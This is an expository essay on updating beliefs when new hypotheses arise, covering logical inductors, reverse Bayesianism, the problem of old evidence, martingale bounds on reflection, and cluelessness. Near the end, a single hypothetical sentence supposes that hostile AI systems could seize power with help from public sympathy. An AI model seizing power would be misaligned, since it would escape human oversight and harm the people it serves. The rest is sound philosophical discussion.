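The agent's prices converge, but it also has no general method for telling how close they are to their limits. Someone who knows long multiplication can work out roughly how many steps they need to multiply 4,817 by 392, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no similar estimate is possible for a logical inductor's prices. Suppose we could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem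 by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence is a theorem, we would eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the price would eventually fail one of the checks. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so we can't calculate those days for every sentence.

The limiting prices fail the criterion. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a trader could exploit an agent that used them unchanged every day. Roughly, the trader takes advantage of very cheap sentences. It can use a series of bits about which the theory implies nothing. Any string of these bits can be extended with a 0 or a 1, and at least one of the two extensions costs no more than half as much as the string so far. Always choosing the cheaper extension gives an endless string whose first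 *n* bits cost at most 2^(−*n*) dollars. The trader can buy one share in each of these beginnings for at most $1 in total, and no theorem will ever exclude the world where all of them pay out. In a working inductor, the trader's orders would push the prices up. It isn't clear how damaging this result is, because the trader gets rich only in a world that no proof will ever confirm. But it means we can't recommend the limiting prices on the grounds that they satisfy the criterion.

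The first day's prices are no better as a prior, since only one trader is active and nearly every sentence has a price of 0. The inductor's real starting point is the list of traders and their weights. Trader 3's weight of 1/8 in the small market limited how far that trader could move a price. Although the weights add up to 1, as prior probabilities do, that 1/8 wasn't the probability of anything, and the trader might have had no hypothesis to be right or wrong about.

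## How old credences should change when a hypothesis arrives

The agent watching the device has just thought of the Thue–Morse rule. Before that, its credences in the fair coin and the biased coin were 0.76 and 0.24, a ratio of 256 to 81. It now has to give the rule some credence and take the same total amount away from the coins. In this small example, two sensible-looking ways of doing this give results that differ by a factor of eighty.

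### Three answers for the device

The agent could recompute its credences as if the rule had been there from the start. Suppose it decides that the rule deserved a prior of 0.01, ten times what the recipe gave it, and takes this equally from the two coins. The new credences are then proportional to each hypothesis's prior times the probability it gave the eight bits:

- Thue–Morse rule: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
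- Fair coin: 0.495 × 1/256 ≈ 0.0019
- Biased coin: 0.495 × 1/809 ≈ 0.0006

The rule has about 80% of the total.

Alternatively, the agent could add the rule now, without crediting it for the bits already printed. The agent would give the rule a credence of 0.01, split the other 0.99 across the coins in their old ratio, and conditionalise as usual from the next bit.

Reverse Bayesianism requires only that the coins stay at 256 to 81. It leaves the rule's share open.

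| | Rule | Fair coin | Biased coin | Chance that the next bit is a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the idea | none | 0.76 | 0.24 | 56% |
| Recompute | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 91% |
| Join without credit | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 56% |
| Reverse Bayesianism | any share *s* | 0.76 × (1 − *s*) | 0.24 × (1 − *s*) | 56% to 100% |

Recomputing and joining without credit both satisfy reverse Bayesianism here, because the rule's 0.01 was taken equally from two equally likely coins. An agent that took all of it from the fair coin would violate reverse Bayesianism by changing the ratio between the coins slightly, to about 251 to 81. It might have reason to do so if, for instance, it had been using "fair coin" as its default for any device without an obvious pattern.

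If the device follows the rule, an agent that added the rule without crediting it for the earlier bits will catch up. Its credence in the rule passes one half after seven more bits, reaches 0.76 after eight and 0.86 after nine. The recomputing agent started at 0.80, so the other agent is eight or nine bits behind. If the next bit breaks the rule, both agents drop the rule, but the recomputing agent will have given odds of ten to one in favor of the wrong bit.

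The two agents' odds on the rule always differ by the same factor, about 389, because the rule made the eight bits about 389 times more probable than the two coins did on average. Giving the rule a credence of 0.01 today is therefore equivalent to giving it a prior of about 1 in 38,500 and recomputing. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, make the general point that any credence you give a new hypothesis now corresponds to some prior you could have chosen retroactively, unless the hypothesis gave the old data a probability of 0. The agents' disagreement is therefore about what prior the rule deserved.

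### States built from acts and consequences

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced reverse Bayesianism in 2013, in *"Reverse Bayesianism": A Choice-Based Theory of Growing Awareness*. They start from the acts a person could choose and their possible consequences, rather than from a list of states, and define a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every act.

Suppose a patient can take a drug or wait, and will end up either well or ill. Two acts with two possible consequences each make 2 × 2 = 4 states. In one, she gets well if she takes the drug and stays ill if she waits. Then she learns of a third possible consequence, getting well but losing her hearing. There are now 3 × 3 = 9 states, and the new consequence appears in five of them.

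| If she takes the drug | If she waits | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| well | well | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| well | ill | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| ill | well | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ill | ill | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| five states with deafness | | none | 0.10 in total |

She could have given the new states any total credence. Under the ratio rule, she must then shrink the four old credences by the same factor, so "well, ill" stays two and a half times as probable as "well, well". If she instead discovers a new act, such as surgery, each old state splits in two according to how the surgery would turn out, making eight states. The rule then preserves the ratios between the pairs' total credences.

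*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes the rule as a formula. For any two events E and F that the agent could already describe,

P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F).

Conditionalisation also preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the states that survive the evidence. Reverse Bayesianism is called "reverse" because it adds states, whereas conditionalisation removes them. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to someone who samples objects one at a time and sometimes draws a kind never seen before. For example, a biologist who nets an unknown species of butterfly would keep the relative probabilities of the species she had already netted.

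The device fits this framework badly. The patient learned of a new consequence, but the agent watching the device already knew that every bit would be a 0 or a 1, and could describe any sequence of them. If we built states from bets on the bits and their payoffs, the Thue–Morse rule would add no new states. Yet if the agent recomputes, its credence that the next bit is a 1 rises from 56% to 91%. "The next bit is a 1" and "the next bit is a 0" are both old events, so the formula seems to forbid a change in their ratio. We can avoid this by including the mechanism in each state and reading the old events as "a coin prints a 1 next" and "a coin prints a 0 next". But then we have to work out which statements the new hypothesis has altered before we can tell which ratios to preserve.

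### When the ratio has to change

Mahtani uses this difficulty against the version of reverse Bayesianism in Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), which applies the ratio rule to statements that have no other statement as a logical part. In her counterexample, you hear someone singing in the shower of a flat. As Pettigrew presents it, your credence is 1/2 that the singer is the landlord and 1/2 that it is Bob. Bob is a tenant and the landlord isn't, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

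Before you thought of the other tenant, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally probable, so the ratio rule keeps them equally probable. But if the other tenant is singing, then a tenant is singing and Bob isn't. The two statements can be equally probable only if your credence that the other tenant is singing is 0, so you can't follow the rule and take the new possibility seriously. That possibility implies one old statement and contradicts the other, just as the Thue–Morse rule implies "the next bit is a 1".

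Karni and Vierø's own version is closer to a rule that covers only the most specific possibilities, here Bob and the landlord, and this example doesn't refute it. Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. In it, you know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give a credence of 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. Pettigrew thinks you could reasonably switch to 1/4 for each of the four positions, because you would have done so had you known about all four from the start. You would then consider Jan twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, when before you considered the two equally likely.

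One might object that ordoliberals are only a subcategory and shouldn't count as much as conservatives. Pettigrew replies that a position's level in a political classification isn't a guide to how common it is, since people can gain politically by getting their own position accepted as a major category.

Another possible defence is that people who violate the ratio rule have usually learned something besides the new hypothesis. If a colleague explains ordoliberalism to you, her doing so might suggest that there are many ordoliberals. *Unforeseen Evidence* offers a more general rule for such cases, under which the agent first expands its state space while preserving the ratios and then conditionalises on what it learned. This probably covers many real violations, but not Pettigrew's example, which stipulates that you learn nothing about how common the positions are.

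The computational account explains both counterexamples simply. Your method was to divide your credence equally among the candidates, and you ran it on an incomplete list. Running it again on the full list gives each of the three possible singers 1/3, so "a tenant is singing" gets 2/3. The ratios change because the omission affected some old statements more than others. With the device, the rule reduces your credence in each coin by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

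But this explanation depends on what the method was. If the method was to divide credence equally among the positions you had heard of, then you calculated 1/3 correctly. For 1/3 to have been a mistake, the method must cover positions you had never heard of, so it must include some way of generating them, as the recipe did for the device's rules. Equal division also has no natural stopping point. If somebody next distinguishes five kinds of conservative, there will be eight positions, and Jan's chance of being a conservative will jump from 1/4 to 5/8. It is hard to believe that your prior had determined that figure all along.

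### The problem of old evidence

Recomputing lets the rule benefit from bits that the agent saw before thinking of it. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980, in a chapter called "Why I Am Not a Bayesian", that Bayesians have no right to do this. If you already know E, your credence in it is 1, and then for any theory H,

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

Under standard Bayesian updating, evidence you already have can't raise your credence in anything. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) gives the example of Einstein, who knew about Mercury's odd orbit by 1907, before he had developed general relativity. Glymour called it absurd that old evidence could not confirm a new theory.

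Unlike the food inspector's problem, this one arises even for a theory that the agent has given a healthy credence.

According to *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008), the philosopher David Christensen considered the obvious reply that nobody should be completely certain of an observation, but thought the problem remained serious. The arithmetic supports him, because P(H and E) can't exceed P(H). If your credence in E is 0.999, conditionalising on E can therefore raise your credence in H by at most about 0.1% of its value.

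*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) denies that there was ever a real problem. On this view, Glymour was wrong to consider one theory in isolation, since Bayesians compare rival theories, and wrong to use the agent's actual credence in the evidence. He should have compared the probability of the evidence if the theory were true with its probability if a rival were true. For the device, those probabilities are 1 under the rule and 1/256 under the fair coin, whatever the agent has already seen.

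The recomputing agent does this calculation. The calculation still needs a prior that does not depend on the old evidence. The agent gets that prior from the recipe, but Einstein would have had to guess it.

### Garber's answer

Daniel Garber, who named the problem of old evidence, developed the reply that Einstein learned a logical fact. In 1983, he added "H entails E" to the agent's language as a separate sentence, which the agent could give a credence between 0 and 1 even if it was a logical truth. Learning this sentence can then raise the agent's credence in H by ordinary conditionalisation.

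Suppose the agent had known the Thue–Morse rule all along and given it a prior of 0.01, but had never worked out what it prints. For all the agent knew, the rule might print any of the 256 strings of eight bits. When the device prints its eight bits, the agent's credence in the rule barely moves, from 0.010 to 0.015. The agent then counts the 1s and finds that the rule prints exactly the string it saw. This match was certain if the device follows the rule and had a 1 in 256 chance otherwise, so the odds on the rule rise 256-fold and the agent's credence rises from 0.015 to 0.80.

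Recomputing gave the same figure, and the agent reached it without breaking any Bayesian rule except logical omniscience. So Garber's answer and the computational account agree exactly in this case. But this agent had a credence of 0.015 in the rule before it did the counting. Like Earman's physics student, an agent that has only just thought of the rule has no such credence to raise.

The answer also depends on the entailment being more probable if H is true than if H is false. This was easy to show for the device, but adding a sentence to the agent's language doesn't guarantee it. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Ellery Eells later found flaws in Garber's arguments.

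### Why a late trader earns nothing from old data

In one respect, a logical inductor handles old evidence worse than a Bayesian who recomputes, though one might expect its lack of logical omniscience to help. Its traders gain influence by making money, which they can do only on trades they have made. Once the deductive process has reported that bit 3 is a 0, a share in that sentence costs about $1 and pays $1. A Thue–Morse trader that joins after the eighth bit therefore can't profit from the first eight bits, even though it would have predicted them.

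If the trader had started with $1 before the first bit and staked all its money each time on the rule's prediction, at the odds implied by the two-coin agent's credences, it would now have about $389. Because it joined late, it has $1. The agent that recomputes and the agent that lets the rule join without credit differ by the same factor of 389.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that people have wanted from a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, including the use of old evidence. They show that logical inductors have the first twelve, and describe the case of old evidence as "interesting but unclear". They think logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in a weak sense, because these inductors get better over time at finding patterns in data they have already seen and using those patterns in new predictions. In their view, a strong solution would also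 have to explain how to generate good scientific theories, and logical inductors do that only by brute force.

An inductor can use old data even though no trader is paid for fitting it, because traders can base their orders on that data. Suppose a trader searches for short rules, picks one that fits all the bits so far, and bets on what the rule predicts next. If this has worked on earlier devices, the trader will have earned plenty of money from predictions made in advance by the time it comes across the Thue–Morse rule, and can bet heavily on the next bit at once. The rule then gets a lot of influence, even though it has no record of its own. If the inductor has never seen another device, no trader has earned money this way, and the Thue–Morse trader has to start from its $1.

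### Does the order matter?

If a new hypothesis gets no credit for predicting evidence the agent already has, the agent's credences depend on whether the hypothesis or the evidence came first. Someone who thinks of the rule before seeing the eight bits ends up with a credence of 0.80 in it, while someone who sees the bits first ends up at 0.01, though both have the same evidence and ideas.

A forum post, *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, requires that the order not matter. It starts from a puzzle raised by the researcher Paul Christiano, in which two agents want to know whether every number has a certain property. The weaker agent has to check small numbers one at a time, and each success is a surprise that supports the general claim. The stronger agent can deduce at once that the small numbers have the property. Because it was always certain of these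 cases, they give it no evidence for the general claim, and it has to work through harder cases to learn what the weaker agent learned easily. The post links this to the problem of old evidence as described by Abram Demski, who works on logical induction.

According to the post, the stronger agent may be right to learn less, because it knows other reasons why the small cases hold and so needs the general claim less to explain them. A reply objects that this works only if those reasons have something in common. If the agent has a separate, unrelated reason for each case, it begins to look like a strange coincidence that they all came out true, and the general claim should become more probable. The post's remedy is to average the effect of each new fact over every order in which the agent could have learned the facts. Game theorists use the same method to divide a team's winnings among its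 members, and call each share the Shapley value.

Recomputing from a fixed prior makes the order in which ideas and data arrive irrelevant, without any averaging. But the order is sometimes informative, because an idea that came to you after you saw the data, unlike one that came before, may have been shaped by the data.

### Theories made to fit the data

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success* defends recomputing, but also warns that a theory built to fit the data should not get much credit for fitting it. People who adjust a theory until it matches the evidence may overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

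Choosing 0.01 as the rule's prior already involved a hidden version of this mistake. Suppose the agent would have been equally impressed by any of a thousand other rules that fitted. If it would have given 0.01 to whichever rule it found, it was in effect giving 0.01 to each of a thousand incompatible hypotheses, and those credences add up to 10. If there were only a hundred such rules and they shared a total prior of 0.01 equally, the Thue–Morse rule would have a prior of 0.0001, and recomputing would give it a credence of just under 4%.

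A prior based on program length automatically prevents a hypothesis from gaining credence by copying the data. Suppose that each extra binary digit in a program halves its prior. The hypothesis "print 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, then toss a fair coin" fits the data perfectly, so its likelihood is 256 times that of the plain fair coin. But writing down the list takes eight extra digits, which divide its prior by 256 and cancel the gain. The Thue–Morse rule eventually does better because it keeps predicting new bits without getting any longer. An agent with this prior need not distinguish between predicting data and fitting them afterwards.

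People can't apply this test to the theories in their heads. Nobody can count the digits in a physicist's understanding of gravity, and a theory that looks simple on paper may need many side assumptions before it predicts anything. Scientists therefore have good reason to give extra weight to predictions made in advance, as they generally do, but not to ignore old evidence. Einstein had little freedom to adjust general relativity to fit Mercury, so its success there was strong evidence, unlike the friend's stories about the stock market.

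### Six arguments and three rules

Philosophers have several good arguments for conditionalisation. Pettigrew tested whether six of them also settle what to do when someone thinks of a new hypothesis without gaining any evidence. The six form three pairs, each with one version about practical payoffs and one about the accuracy of credences.

| What the arguments ask | What they imply for awareness growth |
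|---|---|
| Which plan for changing your credences has the highest expected value, by your prior? | Anything Goes: no constraint |
| Do your prior and your planned credences together guarantee an avoidable loss? | Weak Reflection: your prior must be an average of the credences you might end up with |
| Which new credences does your prior now rate highest? | Conservatism: keep your old credences, if the idea only divides up old possibilities |

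The expected-value arguments fail because your prior doesn't cover the ways your awareness might grow. When you plan how to respond to evidence, each possible world determines what you will learn in it, so you can work out how well a plan would do there. But the worlds you can describe don't specify which new ideas you will have. You also can't consider in detail how you would respond to a new idea, since to wonder how you would respond to the concept *leftist* you must already have it.

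The Weak Reflection Principle constrains plans but permits very strange ones. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You might plan to lower your credence in the left to 5/12 if you learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you learn to distinguish two kinds of conservative. The principle allows this plan because the two credences average to 1/2, even though there is no apparent reason for the plan. Pettigrew also shows that, for any change you might make, some other possible change would balance it. The principle therefore rules out nothing if we use plans only to judge what you actually did.

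Conservatism has the opposite fault, because it forbids a change that Pettigrew considers reasonable. You have learned nothing about Jan, so your old credences still come out best in expectation when you calculate with your prior. When you discover the two kinds of liberal, you should therefore leave your credence in "liberal" at 1/3 and divide it between them, which rules out switching to 1/4 for each of the four possibilities. These arguments also don't help when the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as *leftist* does, because you would need to average over all the possibilities and your prior doesn't cover them all.

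In that last case, though, you do have a reason to change your credences. Suppose you give a credence of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You will then pay £1 each for three tickets, one for each view, that pay £3 if Jan holds that view. You get your money back if Jan holds one of those views, and lose £3 if Jan is a leftist. Once you are aware of leftists, you can see that you might lose money and can't gain any.

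Pettigrew concludes that all these rules apply only if your prior keeps its authority over you. New evidence seldom undermines that authority, because you had usually considered in advance that you might receive it. A new idea often does, typically because you realise you would have started with different credences if you had thought of it at the outset. You may then set a new prior over the larger range of possibilities and update it on all your evidence. The effect is usually local. Learning about leftists may change your views about Jan, but it won't change your estimate of how many white rhinos remain.

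This procedure is almost identical to recomputing, but Pettigrew treats it as something you are permitted to do. On his view, there are many rational priors, and no rule determines when you must abandon yours or which one to adopt next. On the computational account, your prior already determined the answer, so recomputing is a correction you are obliged to make. Pettigrew notes that awareness growth raises no special problem for philosophers who hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. The computational account is similar, except that the credences are fixed separately for each agent, by the agent's own method rather than a universal standard.

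### When open-minded Bayesians reach the truth

One could also judge the answers by their long-run results. If a standard Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a prior above 0, then with probability 1 its predictions approach the correct ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn designed open-minded Bayesians, agents that take in new hypotheses as they go along. Sterkenburg and de Heide investigate whether the same guarantee holds for these agents once the true hypothesis has been proposed.

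The guarantee still holds if only finitely many hypotheses ever arrive, because after the last arrival the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. But it can fail if new hypotheses keep arriving. For example, say a coin gives 1 nine times in ten and the agent already has this hypothesis, but new ones keep arriving, each assigning probability 1 to the next bit being 0. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a credence of 0.2 on arrival, it will never stop overestimating the chance of a 0.

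Recomputing doesn't prevent this and can make it harder to avoid. After ten typical tosses of that coin, the data have a probability of about 4% under the true hypothesis. They have a probability of 1 under a new hypothesis made to fit them perfectly, so even with a prior of just 1/200, the new hypothesis gets more than a tenth of the agent's credence.

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the damage isn't contained even if the agent reserves a fixed stock of prior credence for all future hypotheses, which amounts to a catch-all with a definite prior. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent gives half of this stock to the first new hypothesis, a quarter to the next, and keeps halving the share after that. Each new hypothesis fits all the past tosses perfectly and makes a badly biased prediction about the next one. Every toss doubles the advantage of a perfect fit over the fair-coin hypothesis,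 so one extra toss before a hypothesis arrives makes up for halving its prior. If the new hypotheses are spaced far enough apart, each gets most of the agent's credence when it arrives. Earman had worried that later theories would get priors too small for them ever to compete, but Sterkenburg and de Heide see the opposite danger, that new theories will keep getting too much credence.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a formal version of joining without credit. They treat each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data as well as the agent did, so its credence on arrival is just the prior that the agent took from its stock. They prove that once such an agent has the true hypothesis, its predictions of the next outcome approach the correct ones with probability 1, however many false hypotheses arrive later. They leave open whether the same holds for predictions about the whole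 future. They also point out that real scientists don't accept new hypotheses indefinitely, and tend to look for one only when the existing ones fit the data badly.

This result counts against recomputing only if the agent chooses a new hypothesis's prior after looking at the data, rather than using a recipe that fixed all the priors beforehand. There are 2^*t* possible strings of *t* tosses, and a recipe that can produce a hypothesis copying the string that occurred can also produce one for each of the others. If the copying hypotheses for strings of that length have a total prior of *w* and share it equally, each gets *w*/2^*t*. The one that fits perfectly then gains a factor of 2^*t* relative to the fair coin, which only brings its weight back up to *w*. Since the totals for all the different lengths can't add up to more than 1, *w* must shrink towards 0 as the strings get longer, so copying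 hypotheses that arrive late never come to dominate. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's example, by contrast, the only copying hypothesis the agent gave prior credence to was the one that had turned out to fit.

So recomputing is safe for an agent that has the kind of method the computational account describes. An agent without one can protect itself by adding new hypotheses without giving them credit, though this loses eight or nine bits in the case of the device.

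## What an agent can expect of hypotheses it has not conceived

An agent can't predict which hypothesis it will think of next, since predicting it would mean thinking of it. But it might be able to predict how much its future ideas will change its mind. A mathematician stuck on a conjecture can expect to be much surer about it in a year without having any idea what the missing argument is.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

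An ordinary Bayesian's credence today is an average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a detective will learn tomorrow whether a fingerprint is Miss Scarlet's, and thinks a match is as likely as not. If a match would raise the detective's credence in her guilt to 0.9 and a mismatch would lower it to 0.1, that credence must be 0.5 today. The detective expects the result to change their credence, but the average expected change is zero.

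Garrabrant and colleagues prove something similar for logical inductors, whose prices change because new traders join and new proofs arrive. Take a list of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. Let f be a rule that picks a later day f(*n*) for each day *n*. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_f(n)(φ_n)].

P_n is the inductor's price on day *n*, E_n is its expectation on day *n*, and ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. The inductor learns to set today's price equal to the price it expects on the later day.

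The expectation E_n also comes from prices. To find what the inductor expects of a quantity X between 0 and 1 on day 4, you average its prices for four sentences: "X is above 0", "X is above 1/4", "X is above 1/2" and "X is above 3/4". If they cost $1, 80 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents, the inductor expects X to be 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same result for such quantities in general:

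E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n[E_f(n)(X_n)].

A trader could exploit an inductor that kept breaking this rule. Suppose a share in a sentence costs 50 cents today, but the inductor expects it to cost 60 cents on day 1,000. The trader buys a share for 50 cents and sells, for 60 cents, a contract that pays the share's price on day 1,000. On that day, the trader sells the share and uses the proceeds to settle the contract. The trader keeps 10 cents whatever the share's price is by then, and can do this again each time the inductor makes the same mistake.

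The rule restricts the expected direction of a price change but not its size. The inductor can price "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" at 50 cents while being almost certain that the price will end near $0 or $1. Many of the traders that will move the price may not have joined yet. The inductor can therefore form reasonable expectations about how ideas it hasn't had will affect its prices, without any beliefs about what those ideas are.

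A further theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, concerns what the inductor would believe if it knew its later price. Roughly, it is

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to 0". If you ask the inductor how probable a sentence is, given that it will later price the sentence above 95 cents, it will answer at least about 95%, even if it thinks the sentence unlikely now.

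The exact version has to allow for paradoxes. Let φ be the sentence "the later price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If its later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not trust that price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "the later price is above *p*" with a quantity I_n. It is 0 if the later price is at or below *p*, 1 if the price is clearly above *p*, and rises smoothly in between. If T_n is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem is

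E_n[T_n × I_n] ≳ *p* × E_n[I_n].

These guarantees are of limited use to someone with a single decision to make. They describe what happens as *n* grows, not on any particular day, and they cover a whole list of questions that an efficient program can write out. If "would a campaign against beef do more good than harm?" were the 400th question on such a list, the theorems would still allow a large error on it. The size of the error for any one sentence and day depends on whether the inductor has already learned how that sentence relates to its prices.

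### A bound on changing your mind

West applies the same idea to a single choice in an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose you want to know whether action A has better consequences than action B, counting everyone affected. Let V* be the amount by which your idealised self, who can add up all the consequences, would rate A above B. Let *v* be your current estimate of V*. As you keep thinking, you produce new estimates *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on. In the beef example, the thought that people will switch to smaller animals might change your estimate from positive to negative.

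West, who treats such unawareness as ordinary logical non-omniscience, assumes that you can't predict the direction in which further thought will move your estimate:

E(*v*_k+1, given your estimates up to *v*_k) = *v*_k.

Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. West argues that if you could foresee that thinking harder would lower your estimate, you would already have a reason to lower it. A bookie who knew how you would deliberate could also make money from you by betting on the predictable changes.

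West describes this assumption as a finite analogue of the central property of logical inductors. The comparison makes the assumption more attractive but doesn't prove it, because an inductor meets the condition only approximately and in the long run, while West needs it to hold at every step of one person's thinking about one question. The assumption is better understood as a standard for rational deliberation.

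Let R be the expected sum of the squares of the future changes in your estimate. On the martingale assumption, R is also the variance of V*, which is the expected squared distance between V* and *v*. To see why, suppose there will be only two more changes, *a* and *b*. The square of the total change is *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*². Whatever *a* turns out to be, *b* averages 0, so the middle term averages 0. That leaves the expected value of *a*² + *b*², which is R.

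We can now limit the probability of a flip, meaning that you currently prefer A but would prefer B after unlimited reflection. The limit is

P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/R).

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, a standard result. Suppose *v* is positive, and let D be *v* − V*, the amount by which you overestimate A's advantage. D averages 0, its square averages R, and a flip requires D to be at least *v*. For any positive number *u*, a flip makes (D + *u*)² at least (*v* + *u*)², but (D + *u*)² averages R + *u*². The probability of a flip therefore can't exceed (R + *u*²)/(*v* + *u*)². This is smallest when *u* is R/*v*, which gives R/(R + *v*²), the same limit in another form.

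Suppose your estimate is well above zero and you don't expect it to change much, with *v* = 2 and R = 1. In another case, your estimate is closer to zero and you expect large changes, with *v* = 1 and R = 4.

| *v* | R | Calculation | Highest possible P(flip) | P(flip) if V* has a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/(1 + 4) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/(1 + ¼) | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The bound holds for every possible distribution of V*, so it is often far above the actual probability. In the second case, the worst distribution has an 80% chance that V* is just below 0 and a 20% chance that it is about 5. The average is still 1, so an agent that maximises expected value would choose A even though A is probably very slightly worse. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop thinking than for deciding what to do. For example, to be sure that the probability of a flip is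 at most 5%, you would need *v* to be about 4.4 times the square root of R.

### Whether the largest considerations come first

The inequality is useful only if you can estimate R, which depends on considerations you haven't thought of. West accepts that past reversals are evidence of more to come, and proposes using them to estimate R. He suggests a "stick-breaking" model, in which each consideration takes a share of whatever movement is left, like a piece broken off a stick.

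In a simple version, each consideration removes half of the remaining uncertainty. If the squares of your first four changes were 8, 4, 2 and 1, you would expect the rest to be about 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. R would be their sum, 1, and with an estimate of 2 you would be in the first row of the table. If the next squared change were 6 instead of 0.5, you would have to raise your estimate of R. In West's own illustration, an unexpectedly large change at the sixth step likewise increases the remaining uncertainty.

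This works only if large considerations tend to come up early. West calls the order "size-biased", a statistical term for drawing items with probability proportional to size. If three considerations had sizes of 10, 3 and 1, the largest would come first with probability 10/14, or 71%. With this order, the remaining movement would usually shrink as you went on, and you could stop once the bound was low enough. You would still be uncertain about the world, but West thinks precise credences suit such uncertainty much better.

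West calls the assumption about order his key controversial claim. To support it, he imagines choosing between two AI safety research projects. You would first ask how soon each could finish and how useful its results would be. You would ask which one your friend Bob finds cooler only after very long deliberation. Bob's opinion might matter most, perhaps because he becomes an influential politician in five years, but West says that you were still right, according to your own model, to leave it until last.

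This defence works well if nobody could have foreseen Bob's career, because learning about it would then be new evidence that reflection could not have supplied. The defence is weaker if Bob had already told you he was running for office and you hadn't connected this with your choice. You could then have found a large consideration just by thinking, and would have found it late. West believes that such cases are rare, and that the most convincing reversals he knows of came from facts people didn't have at the time. He admits that it is hard to assemble a persuasive set of examples either way.

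R is also your own expectation of how your thinking will go. If you are overconfident about having covered the main points, your R will be too small and the bound too low, even though the inequality is correct. West grants that the bound does not guarantee that your information is good or that R will be small. Someone who discovered a major new consideration every day would have a large R and could not rule out a flip.

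### How a chess engine decides to stop

West's evidence that an agent can manage this in practice comes from chess. A beginner may see that a bishop can capture a pawn but overlook a pin that makes the capture a blunder. With unlimited computation, the beginner could have worked out every consequence of the move, so all unawareness in chess is computational.

Strong chess engines have the same problem because they can't search the whole game. Stockfish, the leading engine, sets its search time using several factors, including how often its choice of best move has changed. In West's example, its choice is a knight move until the 16th round of the search, when it switches to a bishop move and extends the search time. It switches back in the 18th round. By the 20th, its choice has stayed the same for three rounds, so it stops searching and plays the knight move.

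Pedro Afonso objected in the comments on West's post that chess engines' heuristics work because developers trained them on many games. A new position usually resembles the old ones, and engines can fail badly when it doesn't. We can't assume that the future will resemble the cases on which we formed our habits of judgement.

West replied that Cantelli's inequality, which requires no assumption about the distribution, supports Stockfish's stopping rule. He conceded that the estimate of R does require one and that some scepticism about it is warranted. This grants most of the objection, because an engine's record of changed moves is a good guide to further changes only because developers have checked how such records turn out over many games, and an altruist wondering about the next thousand years has had no comparable practice. West told another commenter that he would like to vary an engine's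 settings and see how much worse it played. He said the comparison with chess would be weaker if the rule worked only with finely tuned settings.

### The case for suspending judgement

West is answering an argument that DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides into three premises:

1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that your idealised self would give A a higher expected value.
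2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no such reason, and you can't create one by picking a precise number or a best guess.
3. Because of unawareness, your understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

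DiGiovanni supports the third premise partly by arguing that people have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good policy look bad, so we should expect to discover more. One of his examples comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution.

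West can use a history like this to set a larger R, but DiGiovanni doubts that it supports any particular number. Suppose you campaign for the welfare of digital minds, AI systems that may have experiences, and then it occurs to you that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for hostile ones to seize power. Should this make you more pessimistic about the considerations you still haven't thought of?

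To answer by conditionalisation, you would need to know how likely you were to have this thought if the undiscovered considerations were mostly bad for your campaign, and how likely if they were mostly good. If it was twice as likely in the first case, the odds that they are mostly bad should double. But you have very little basis for thinking it was twice as likely rather than equally likely or half as likely.

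The ideas that occur to you are also a biased sample. People who are eager to act may think mostly of reasons for acting, while cautious people may think mostly of dangers. Everyone's ideas depend on what they find interesting, what they happen to read and whom they talk to. This is also a problem for West's claim about order, because an interesting consideration may come up long before an important one.

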